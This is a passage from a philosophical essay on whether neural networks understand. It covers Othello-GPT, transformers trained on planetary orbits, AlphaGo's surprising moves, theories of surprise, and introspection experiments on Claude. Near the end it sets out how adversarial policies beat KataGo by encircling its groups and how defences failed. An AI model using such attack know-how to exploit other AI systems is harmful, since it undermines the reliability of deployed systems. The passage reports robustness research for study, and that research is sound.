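The network doesn't always depend on its representation of the board to the same extent. In positions after about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and the probes became less accurate. Late in the game, most of the few remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. But editing the represented board still changed the predictions in these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the board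 and a shortcut.

### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz think that findings like these let us ask which mechanism produced a given performance, instead of the yes-or-no question of whether language models understand. They distinguish three grades of understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* means having one internal feature for the many ways something can appear. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. *State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting such features into facts and, in the better cases, updating them. Othello-GPT has been classed as having this kind of understanding. *Principled understanding* means having a compact procedure that covers a whole class of cases.

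Their example of the third grade is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2, but with 113 steps instead of 12. At first the network only memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. The researchers found that it had turned numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2. The network did this on several circles at once and combined the results. So training had replaced something like a table of answers with a procedure.

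A sceptic can compare Othello-GPT to a climate model. An expert can find jet streams in the climate model's output, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a linear probe can easily read the board from Othello-GPT's internal state, and that changing this representation of the board changes the network's moves. Both points are good, but the second matters more, because a network can contain easily read information that it doesn't use. Beckmann and Queloz also found that the probe directions for neighbouring squares are close together, so a plot of them looks like a board. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't test whether the network uses the arrangement, and Li and colleagues had seen a jumbled version of it even in an untrained network.

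Larger models rarely fit into one grade. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, uses one set of features to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, which together give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some little better than memory. They conclude that a model can understand something and still deserve less trust than a person with the same success rate, because next time a shortcut may override the better mechanism. They accept that people use shortcuts too, but think that people can override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases.

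This way of grading has the advantage that evidence can change the grade, and that a model can get different grades for different tasks. But a pocket calculator adds by a general procedure, and few people would give it the highest grade. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network found its procedure in the examples, while an engineer gave the calculator its own. That distinction is sensible, but it means the grade depends on how the mechanism arose as well as on the mechanism itself.

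There is a similar gap between having an internal board and representing *Othello*. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "bridge principles" for what connects an internal model to its target. For Othello-GPT, these include the convention that matches each code number to a square. The moves can't fully determine this convention, because rotating the board 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game. Like the octopus with its compass words, the network can learn how the squares are related but not which corner is A1. Those who explain a representation's content by its function would add that training kept the internal board because it tracked positions in Othello, which would make it about Othello in either orientation.

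### Whose discs are "mine"?

Beckmann and Queloz warn against drawing large conclusions from a closed game in which each of 64 squares has three possible states and nothing is hidden. Most of what people deal with is open-ended and uncertain. A network that can track the board may be unable to track what happens in a kitchen, and only further tests can settle the question.

Even a complete model of a kitchen would not be a world in the phenomenological sense, though the label "mine" makes this easy to overlook. Nanda and colleagues chose the word for convenience and could have used "to move" instead. The network has no side, since it predicts both players' moves in turn, and the discs that count as "mine" change after every move. Li and colleagues trained a second version on championship games. It picks up some strategy, and its predictions depend on squares all over the board, as an expert's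 moves do. But it also predicts both players' moves, including the loser's.

A person who calls a disc hers usually hopes to keep it, and if she loses a whole row, she may groan, blame herself or suggest another game. Othello-GPT can represent the capture and will then predict different moves, but it also switches uncaptured discs between "mine" and "theirs" whenever the turn passes.

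## A network trained on planetary orbits: has it found the law of gravity?

Planetary orbits are a clearer test than Othello of whether a network has learned the rules behind its data, because orbits can be predicted without knowing the law of gravity. Astronomers could predict them from their shapes for nearly eighty years before anyone published the law.

### From ellipses to a force

In 1609 Johannes Kepler reported that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Someone who knows a planet's ellipse, and how the planet speeds up near the sun, can work out where it will be years from now. But knowing the ellipse is useful only for finding that planet's position.

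Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, gives the force between any two bodies:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula implies Kepler's ellipses, but it also applies to problems other than planetary orbits. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared. That is about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the acceleration calculated from the Moon's orbit.

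The usual contrast separates two ways of predicting an orbit, continuing a known curve and working out a force. It is a little unfair to Kepler, who also looked for a physical cause and thought a force from the sun drove the planets round.

### Accurate orbits and strange forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a transformer would learn. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star, and recorded every body's position weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins. The map is 100 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so a bin covers about two million kilometres, and the Earth travels roughly eight bin-widths in a week. They trained the network, which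 had 109 million parameters, to predict the next position in each sequence.

The network's predictions were extremely accurate. On solar systems outside the training data, its R² was above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. When predicting 100 steps ahead, the network still had a mean squared error about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that leaves each planet where it was.

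Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system and asked it to predict the rest. The true forces all point at the sun and grow as a planet approaches it, but the network predicted them poorly.

A larger test covered the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so no network could work out m₁ from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true forces from every test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for within each system. They then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies:

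| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance, so they imply that a star pulls just as hard on a planet twice as far away. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had built a different law for each sample.

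That reading may take the formulas too seriously. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and nested cosines more likely describe scattered errors than a law inside the network. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues also gave the task to a very simple method that had the true positions, velocities and masses, and based each prediction on the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law for all five galaxies, although the method contains no law of gravity either. So the test detects whether a learner treats physically similar cases as similar, not whether it contains a formula. The transformer apparently doesn't treat such cases as similar.

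### How the inductive bias probe works

Physicists can write the same theory of mechanics in terms of energy instead of force, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It measures how a network extrapolates from a few examples. Unlike the probes on Othello-GPT, it doesn't read the network's activations.

The idea comes from the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, if any pattern at all could lie behind the data, no learner does better on average than any other, so a learner that is good at some patterns must be bad at others. A learner with a model of Othello should be good at patterns that depend on the board. The test works like this:

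1. The researchers choose a world model, which determines the *state* behind each input. In Othello, two lists of moves have the same state if they lead to the same board.
2. They invent a task by assigning each state an answer, 0 or 1, at random.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task and record its answers on other inputs.
4. They repeat this with 100 random tasks and compare the answers across all of them.

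They calculate two numbers from the answers. The inductive bias towards *respecting* state (R-IB) is the share of same-state pairs that get the same answer. The inductive bias towards *distinguishing* state (D-IB) is the share of different-state pairs that get different answers.

Suppose games a and b lead to board X, while games c and d lead to board Y. Two boards allow four tasks, and a flawed learner might answer as follows:

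| Correct answers | a | b | c | d | Same-board pairs that agree | Different-board pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

Six of the eight same-board pairs agree, so R-IB is 0.75. Twelve of the sixteen different-board pairs agree, so D-IB is 0.25. A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because both boards have the same correct answer in two of the tasks. The published scores use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are necessary because a learner that always answered 0 would agree on every same-board pair but never distinguish different boards.

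A planet has too many possible states to list, so for orbits Vafa and colleagues checked whether similar combinations of position, velocity and mass led to similar answers. They mostly didn't, and the network also often gave similar answers for very different states. The result was still poor when the researchers made the task easier by training on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and revealing two answers from each test orbit.

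### Grouping positions by their legal next moves

The researchers also tested five kinds of network on two simpler worlds. In one, the lattice world, a walker stands on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay, but can't step off either end. The state is the walker's position. Every network's top prediction was a legal step 100 per cent of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

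The difference in design may explain this. An LSTM can use only its memory, so it has to store the walker's exact position to recognise when the walker reaches an end. A transformer can reread the whole list of steps each time and recalculate whether the walker is at an end.

On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer fine-tuned on the same small tasks without first training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict legal moves made the network worse at telling boards apart on a new task.

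Vafa and colleagues suspected that the transformer was grouping boards by their legal next moves, which are all that a move predictor needs. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, and the other four kinds of network also scored lower on these pairs. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced often had some wrong squares but still allowed the right moves.

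This is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to predict moves, because the inductive bias probe tests whether a network also uses the board when it has to learn something else from 100 examples. With more examples, the board does seem to help. After fine-tuning to judge whether black or white had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights.

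### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result afterwards might be caused by the test itself. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but kept the weights fixed and trained only a linear probe to estimate the force from the network's activations. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the first probe's accuracy depended in good part on what the network had computed.

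They also found that fine-tuning had made the network's internal signals for speed and distance from the star harder to read, but not the signal for mass. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could reduce its loss on these few orbits with shortcuts that would fail elsewhere.

This is a good reason not to conclude that the original network contained nothing about force, but a weaker explanation of everything Vafa and colleagues found. The star's mass was constant in the test on our solar system, but it varied tenfold in the systems behind the five strange formulas. The case for a hidden law of gravity is also incomplete. The best formula that Internò and colleagues recovered adds a sine term to a 1/r² term, and for Venus, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. A probe also can't show that the network uses the force in its predictions.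 Showing that would take edits like those made to Othello-GPT.

### How context length changes what the network learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the network failed to learn Newton's law and blame its design, beginning with the 7,000 bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so bin 4,000 is at first no more like bin 4,001 than like bin 12, and the network has to learn their order from data. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from the trained network's lists, they got an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that without a good map of these positions a network can't work out distances, let alone how force depends on them.

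More data would help, but in Liu and colleagues' small experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The argument has a gap, though. The same network predicts positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must make up for much of what the lists lack. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might store the map in a form their linear probe would miss.

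Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with plain coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse than bins. According to Liu and colleagues, this happens because the network uses its own predictions as input for the next ones, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. Plain coordinates then worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

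The resulting network, which had a context of 100 positions, was still not Newtonian. Linear probes could read the size and orientation of each orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, the probes could read the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. The shift was gradual at context lengths in between.

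Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in units that make the acceleration there 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If nothing pulled on it, it would repeat its last step and arrive at (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull moves it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is right to three decimal places. Kepler's method is very hard to use with such a short context, because two positions are too few to determine an ellipse by geometry alone.

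The example also makes the result less surprising. In this set-up the force is the difference between the straight-line step and the true step, so any network that predicts well from two positions has to compute something equivalent to it. That quantity still counts as a representation of force, because the prediction depends on it and it can be wrong. But there is some doubt about the original network's 0.91 correlation as evidence that it represents force. The correlation corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, and Liu and colleagues' long-context network had a slightly higher R² while mainly tracking ellipses.

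The network with the long context also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one that works like Kepler.

### Who supplied the law?

Liu and colleagues describe locality in time, the idea that the next state depends only on the immediate past, as a minimal assumption about nature. But they chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation of motion needs exactly two. They also knew to look for force, and they concede that their network doesn't output any law. So they supplied the kind of law. But two positions would have served just as well if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, so the network had to get the inverse square from the orbits.

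The network also learned only part of Newton's formula. It learned how the pull changes with distance but nothing about mass, because every orbit in this experiment goes round the same star. If the star's mass varied, the network would need at least three positions, since two would give the planet's place and velocity but not the strength of the pull.

Human physicists also start with assumptions. Newton had Kepler's ellipses and the principle, from Galileo and Descartes, that a body left alone keeps moving in a straight line. No table of planetary positions contains that principle. We also say that a physics student understands gravity even though her lecturer told her what sort of equation to look for. It would therefore be unfair to require a network to find the law of gravity without any assumptions.

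Still, physicists can change their own assumptions in a way this network can't. They eventually gave up Newton's force for Einstein's curved spacetime, partly because Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit. A network with a context of two positions can't respond to a bad fit by looking at a third. Its designers can change the context, and in this experiment they were the ones who noticed a failure and tried a different kind of explanation.

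Less drastic help also changes what a network learns. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and a long context, but also trained the network to predict each planet's angular momentum. This combines mass, distance and sideways speed, and stays constant as a planet goes round. The extra task reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14, although results without the task varied enormously between training runs. In another version, the network predicted displacements relative to the star, and an extra task linked its internal states for the same planet over time. After fine-tuning on 25 forces per orbit, its average agreement with the true force direction was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. This improvement comes from a single pre-training run and still leaves the network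 far from the law of gravity.

Christou and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecaster can be less physically consistent. Angular momentum drifted more in the predictions of their most accurate forecaster than in those of a less accurate one.

Some of these networks learned ellipses and one learned forces, and researchers still disagree about what the original network learned. "It only adjusts statistically" is true of all of them, as it was of the system that learned to add, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Excellent predictions don't distinguish between them either, so an R² of 0.9999 doesn't prove that a network has discovered physics.

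### Language models in worlds with altered laws

Unlike the network trained on orbits, large language models have been trained on text that states Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet around a star, with numbers attached to ten of the positions, but didn't mention that the numbers were forces. In the example they print, the number at (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.00002908. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the star, 728, gives about 0.0212, and the other number shown gives nearly the same product. Someone who suspected an inverse-square law could therefore find every missing number by dividing that product by the squared distance. Most of the models' answers were poor, so being able to state the law hadn't led them to apply it.

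Those models are now old, and a harder test is whether a model can find a law that it hasn't read about. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tested models that also take in images, and they did badly at working out altered rules of collision from examples. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets language models investigate simulated particles. In one of its worlds, a model correctly found that gravity weakened in proportion to distance rather than to its square. But it missed a steady northward push on the particles, and it treated all 26 particles as sources of gravity when only the central one was.

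In both tests, the model is told that there is something to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell their models this in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*. They put 12 recent language models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, where the models could push and throw things and build instruments. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law was different from ours. Another language model judged the results, and a discovery counted only if the tested model identified the law correctly and its experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 per cent of its runs and the other 11 models in none. Claude Opus 5 named the right law equally often, but never with adequate evidence.

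In one room, a force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing anything briefly switches the force off. When Astra saw the ball start moving again after a delay, it postponed its planned collision test and measured the delay until it had worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Raising its limit from 100 turns to 500 did not produce a similar improvement, because it still stopped after about 40, sometimes without answering questions it had raised itself.

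## AlphaGo and an unexpected move: what does being surprised require?

An explorer has to notice that something in a room went differently than expected before finding out that the room has unusual physics. People usually notice such things by being surprised. AlphaGo's 2016 Go match helps us ask whether a machine can be surprised too, because we can use the program's numerical output to see what it predicted and when its predictions changed.

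AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

### Two moves at 1 in 10,000

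AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search. Its developers trained a *policy network* on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players to predict which move a person would play next. A *value network*, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo searched through many continuations and played the move it had tried most often in the search.

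In game two, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side towards the centre. It was on the fifth line from the edge, which players had long thought too high because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. AlphaGo won the game, and the American Go E-Journal reported that Lee was more than surprised afterwards, saying he was speechless.

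In game four, Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a white stone placed between black ones in the middle of the board. Google DeepMind gives this move and AlphaGo's move 37 the same probability, 1 in 10,000. According to a Google statement reproduced on History of Information, for move 37 this was the chance that a *human* would play it. An event with that probability has a surprisal of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

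So the two moves have the same surprisal, although AlphaGo chose one of them itself. The figure for move 37 measures how unlikely a human player was to choose it, but AlphaGo's search had looked further ahead and found that the move was good. It would be misleading to call 13.3 bits a measure of AlphaGo's surprise, since one part of the program can give a very low probability to a move that another part chooses. Surprisal also varies between predictors. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, would make one exchange of stones first and then play the same move.

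A low probability did affect what AlphaGo examined. Its search gave each possible move a bonus proportional to p/(1 + n), where p is the policy network's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. The search has to try a move with a probability of 0.3 about 3,000 times before its bonus falls to that of an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search therefore rarely tries an unlikely move unless the likely ones turn out badly. Uberdude, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion on a Go forum, guesses that the search neglected move 78 for this reason. If the figure came from the policy network, AlphaGo had probably spent little time on the wedge before Lee played it.

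### The estimate fell nine moves later

AlphaGo replied to the wedge with a mistake at move 79. In tweets quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program "thought" it was doing well and realised its error only at move 87. He explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. Lee won when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*.

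Lee's improbable wedge therefore came nine moves before the large change in AlphaGo's estimate. The estimate may have been reasonable when Lee played the move. The American Go E-Journal reports that Michael Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, later concluded that the wedge didn't work. If he is right, AlphaGo could have answered it and kept its lead, and the 70 per cent estimate became badly wrong only after the program's reply.

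AlphaGo's weights probably stayed the same throughout its match against Lee Sedol. According to a post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a developer said in an interview that the same version was playing the whole match. A forum post is weak evidence, but it fits the published design, in which training takes place before play and a game changes only the search's temporary record of continuations. The developers could learn from the loss in game four, but it probably didn't change the program that played game five.

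In that game AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die at move 58, which looked like another blunder. In *Challenge Match*, Fan Hui, a professional who had himself lost to AlphaGo, found from the program's data that its win rate had barely changed. By about move 68 it had climbed above 70 per cent. Fan thinks the real effect was on Lee, whose unexpected gain gave him a sense of superiority. Lee then retreated to safety at move 79, where Fan would have expected him to fight nine times out of ten, and lost the game. Fan can't know this for certain, but surprise is familiar for affecting people this way, by changing their mood and therefore what they do next. AlphaGo's search had no counterpart to this, since it didn't use the size of earlier errors to choose later moves.

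### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Surprisal scores an event by how improbable it was. *Bayesian surprise* scores how much the event changes the observer's beliefs. Its formula compares the probability of each hypothesis h before and after the evidence:

Bayesian surprise = Σ p(h after) × log₂ [p(h after) / p(h before)]

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The chance of heads on the first toss is 0.75, which is half of 1 plus half of 0.5. After one head, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to two thirds. A tail would show that the coin is fair.

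| Toss | Surprisal (bits) | Chance of two heads, before and after | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss, heads | 0.415 | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.082 |
| First toss, tails | 2 | 0.50 → 0 | 1 |
| Another tail after that | 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

The second tail still has a surprisal of 1 bit, because heads was just as likely, but the observer learns nothing about the coin from it. A thousand further tosses would add a thousand bits of surprisal but no Bayesian surprise. Television static is similar, since any particular pattern of dots is extremely improbable, yet people soon stop watching. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who developed the measure in the 2000s, recorded where people looked while watching video clips. About 72 per cent of gaze shifts went to places with more Bayesian surprise than average.

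AlphaGo didn't update its estimates by Bayes' rule, but its win estimate can be treated as a belief about who will win. If that estimate stayed at 70 per cent after move 78, the move had a surprisal of 13.3 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0. Hassabis didn't say how far the estimate fell at move 87. If it fell from 70 to 30 per cent, the Bayesian surprise was 0.49 bits.

Bayesian surprise is closer to the everyday idea, because people are surprised when something changes their minds. But it still leaves out the attitude of finding that things are not as you took them to be. A spreadsheet can calculate every number in the table, and change a cell from 0.50 to 0.67, without having that attitude.

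### The missing coin

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, an essay from 1982, sets a much higher standard. He imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, emptying the pocket and finding no coin. His argument from there goes roughly like this:

1. He can be surprised only if he believed that the coin was there. Without any belief about it he might be startled, as people are by a sudden bang, but not surprised.
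2. It isn't enough that he had the belief and then lost it. He has to be aware of a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now.
3. That awareness is a belief about a belief, so he needs the concept of belief, which is the concept of a state that can be true or false.
4. To have this concept, he needs the idea of an objective world that is independent of what he thinks about it.
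5. Only creatures that communicate in language have that idea.

Davidson claims that nobody could have beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind, though he doesn't claim that people reflect on every belief they hold. For him, the capacity for surprise therefore distinguishes thinking from merely reacting well. A creature without that capacity may still tell colours apart, learn and generalise to new stimuli.

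Davidson takes one of his examples from a critic, Donald Weiss, who imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet with no language. Arthur heats a piece of metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it won't bend. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Weiss thinks Arthur must have reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur has done so if he is really surprised, but doubts that the behaviour shows surprise.

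The last step is the weakest, and Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to prove it. He offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground can see which direction an object is in but can't work out how far away it is without a second viewpoint. Davidson thinks a second creature, by responding to the same object and talking about it, supplies the second viewpoint from which a world independent of both creatures makes sense. The analogy makes it plausible that a second creature helps, but it is much less clear that the two have to talk to each other.

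### A monkey that expected a banana

In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under a cup. While the monkey wasn't looking, he swapped the banana for lettuce, which monkeys in his laboratory normally ate. The monkey lifted the cup, left the lettuce, looked around and under the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people watching. Human infants look longer at outcomes that seem impossible, months before they can talk.

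Such cases undermine one of two steps in Davidson's argument, depending on how much the "concept of belief" involves. On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it can understand that someone else believes something false. Many children fail the standard tests of this until they are about four, but a three-year-old who finds her biscuit gone can clearly be surprised, so surprise doesn't require the concept. On a modest reading, the concept is only a grasp that things can be different from how one took them to be. The monkey had no language, but its search is decent evidence that it grasped this, so the concept doesn't seem to require language.

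Davidson could answer that the monkey just kept looking for banana, as a robot vacuum cleaner keeps looking for its dock. Searching is weak evidence by itself. The monkey's refusal of lettuce, which it usually eats, is better evidence because it suggests that the monkey's expectation of banana still influenced how it treated the lettuce. This doesn't prove that the monkey thought "I was wrong", but people who pat an empty pocket may not think that either. They may only think "It's gone!", which is a thought about the coin rather than about their own belief.

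Roberto Casati and Elena Pasquinelli (2007), in *How can you be surprised?*, question Davidson's order of explanation. They distinguish stable beliefs from volatile expectations, which a perceiver produces on the spot, and suggest that surprise gives people access to states they weren't aware of having. Someone who walks downstairs in the dark and finds one step fewer than expected had probably formed no view about the number of steps. She learns from the jolt what her body was prepared for. If so, people often discover their expectations by being surprised, and don't need to be aware of them beforehand. This is compatible with Davidson's claim that surprise *leads* to a belief about a belief, but makes it harder to hold that a creature must already have the concept of belief to be surprised.

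### Crossing out what one expected

Edmund Husserl described a case that involves more than a changed number but less than a belief about a belief. In *Experience and Judgment*, published in 1939 after his death, he considers someone looking at a ball that seems evenly red and round. She expects the back to be red and round too. When the ball turns, the back is green and dented, and her expectation is disappointed.

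Husserl says that when the green appears, the expected red stays in her awareness as something crossed out. The crossing-out also applies to what she saw earlier, because she now takes the ball to have been green at the back all along. It is only ever partial, since she must still see the same ball for the green to conflict with anything. All this happens in perception, before she makes any judgement, and Husserl thinks the idea of "not" originates here.

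This account fits the monkey's case well, since the monkey can notice that the banana is missing without having a concept of belief. It also explains why a person isn't surprised when she corrects her grip on a light cup without noticing. Her arm adjusts, but she doesn't experience any expectation as cancelled.

AlphaGo's estimate at move 87 doesn't meet this condition, even setting aside whether anything appears to the program. A fall from 70 to 30 per cent can mean that the position got worse or that it was never as good as 70 per cent suggested. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Wednesday at 10 per cent on Monday and at 90 per cent on Tuesday need not think her Monday forecast was a mistake. To cross out the old estimate, AlphaGo would have had to return to the position at move 79, search it again in light of the later moves and mark the earlier figure as too high. Hassabis did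 this in his tweets, and players do it when they go over a lost game.

Training comes closer than play does. When developers train a value network, they adjust its estimates for positions throughout a game towards the final result, so a loss would lead them to go back and lower an optimistic estimate for move 79. But the adjustment overwrites the old estimate, and the network keeps no record that the earlier figure was its own mistake. An engineer could easily add a log of past estimates and a routine that re-examines them after every large drop. Such a program would have a working counterpart to Husserl's crossing-out, although he would still deny that the program had experienced a disappointed expectation.

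### Confident programs and encircled groups

Later Go programs are far stronger than the one Lee played, but their estimates can stay wrong for much longer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat one such program, KataGo. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

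The opponent's main trick was to place a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it with a ring, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo had plenty of time to save its stones, but its estimated chance of winning stayed high until shortly before the capture, when it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. Nobody has fully explained the error. One suggestion is that the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring the information goes round and gets counted again.

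Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): a version of KataGo trained on examples of the trick, another version they trained through repeated rounds against new attackers, and a program they built on a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against each defence, often with variations on the same ring.

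The measures also diverge in these games, but differently than at move 78. Lee's wedge was improbable and led to a late correction, whereas an attacker can build a ring out of ordinary moves that even a program monitoring surprisal would not flag. Bayesian surprise arrives only at the end, when the program's estimate collapses. A program that only compared its estimates over time would do no better, because they don't drop for most of the game.

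People can also be confidently wrong, and Lee may have lost game five because he was in a good mood. But a competent amateur can see that the ring is in danger, and someone who has lost to the trick once will probably look out for it next time. KataGo's developers had to train it on more examples of the trick, and even then it could not reliably handle the next variation.

### Planted words

Language models may come closer to Davidson's standard, because they can produce sentences about their own earlier states. It is hard to tell whether such a sentence depends on the earlier state or only on the preceding text. A chatbot can write "I was wrong about the date" based on the conversation alone, which contains both its earlier answer and the user's correction.

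Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to separate the two. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he first recorded the pattern of activations that a word such as "bread" produced in a model. He then told the model that he might plant a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations while it was processing something unrelated. In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a planted concept and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 runs with nothing planted, it never reported a concept. To check that the planting didn't simply make the model say yes to everything, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In the successful cases, the model reported that something was unusual before the concept appeared in its output, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words.

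A second experiment is more relevant to surprise. Lindsey showed a model a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly, asked which word it brought to mind, and inserted "bread" as though the model had answered. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. When he repeated the test but planted the "bread" pattern in the activations before the inserted answer, the model accepted the word more often and sometimes invented a reason for it. Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect.

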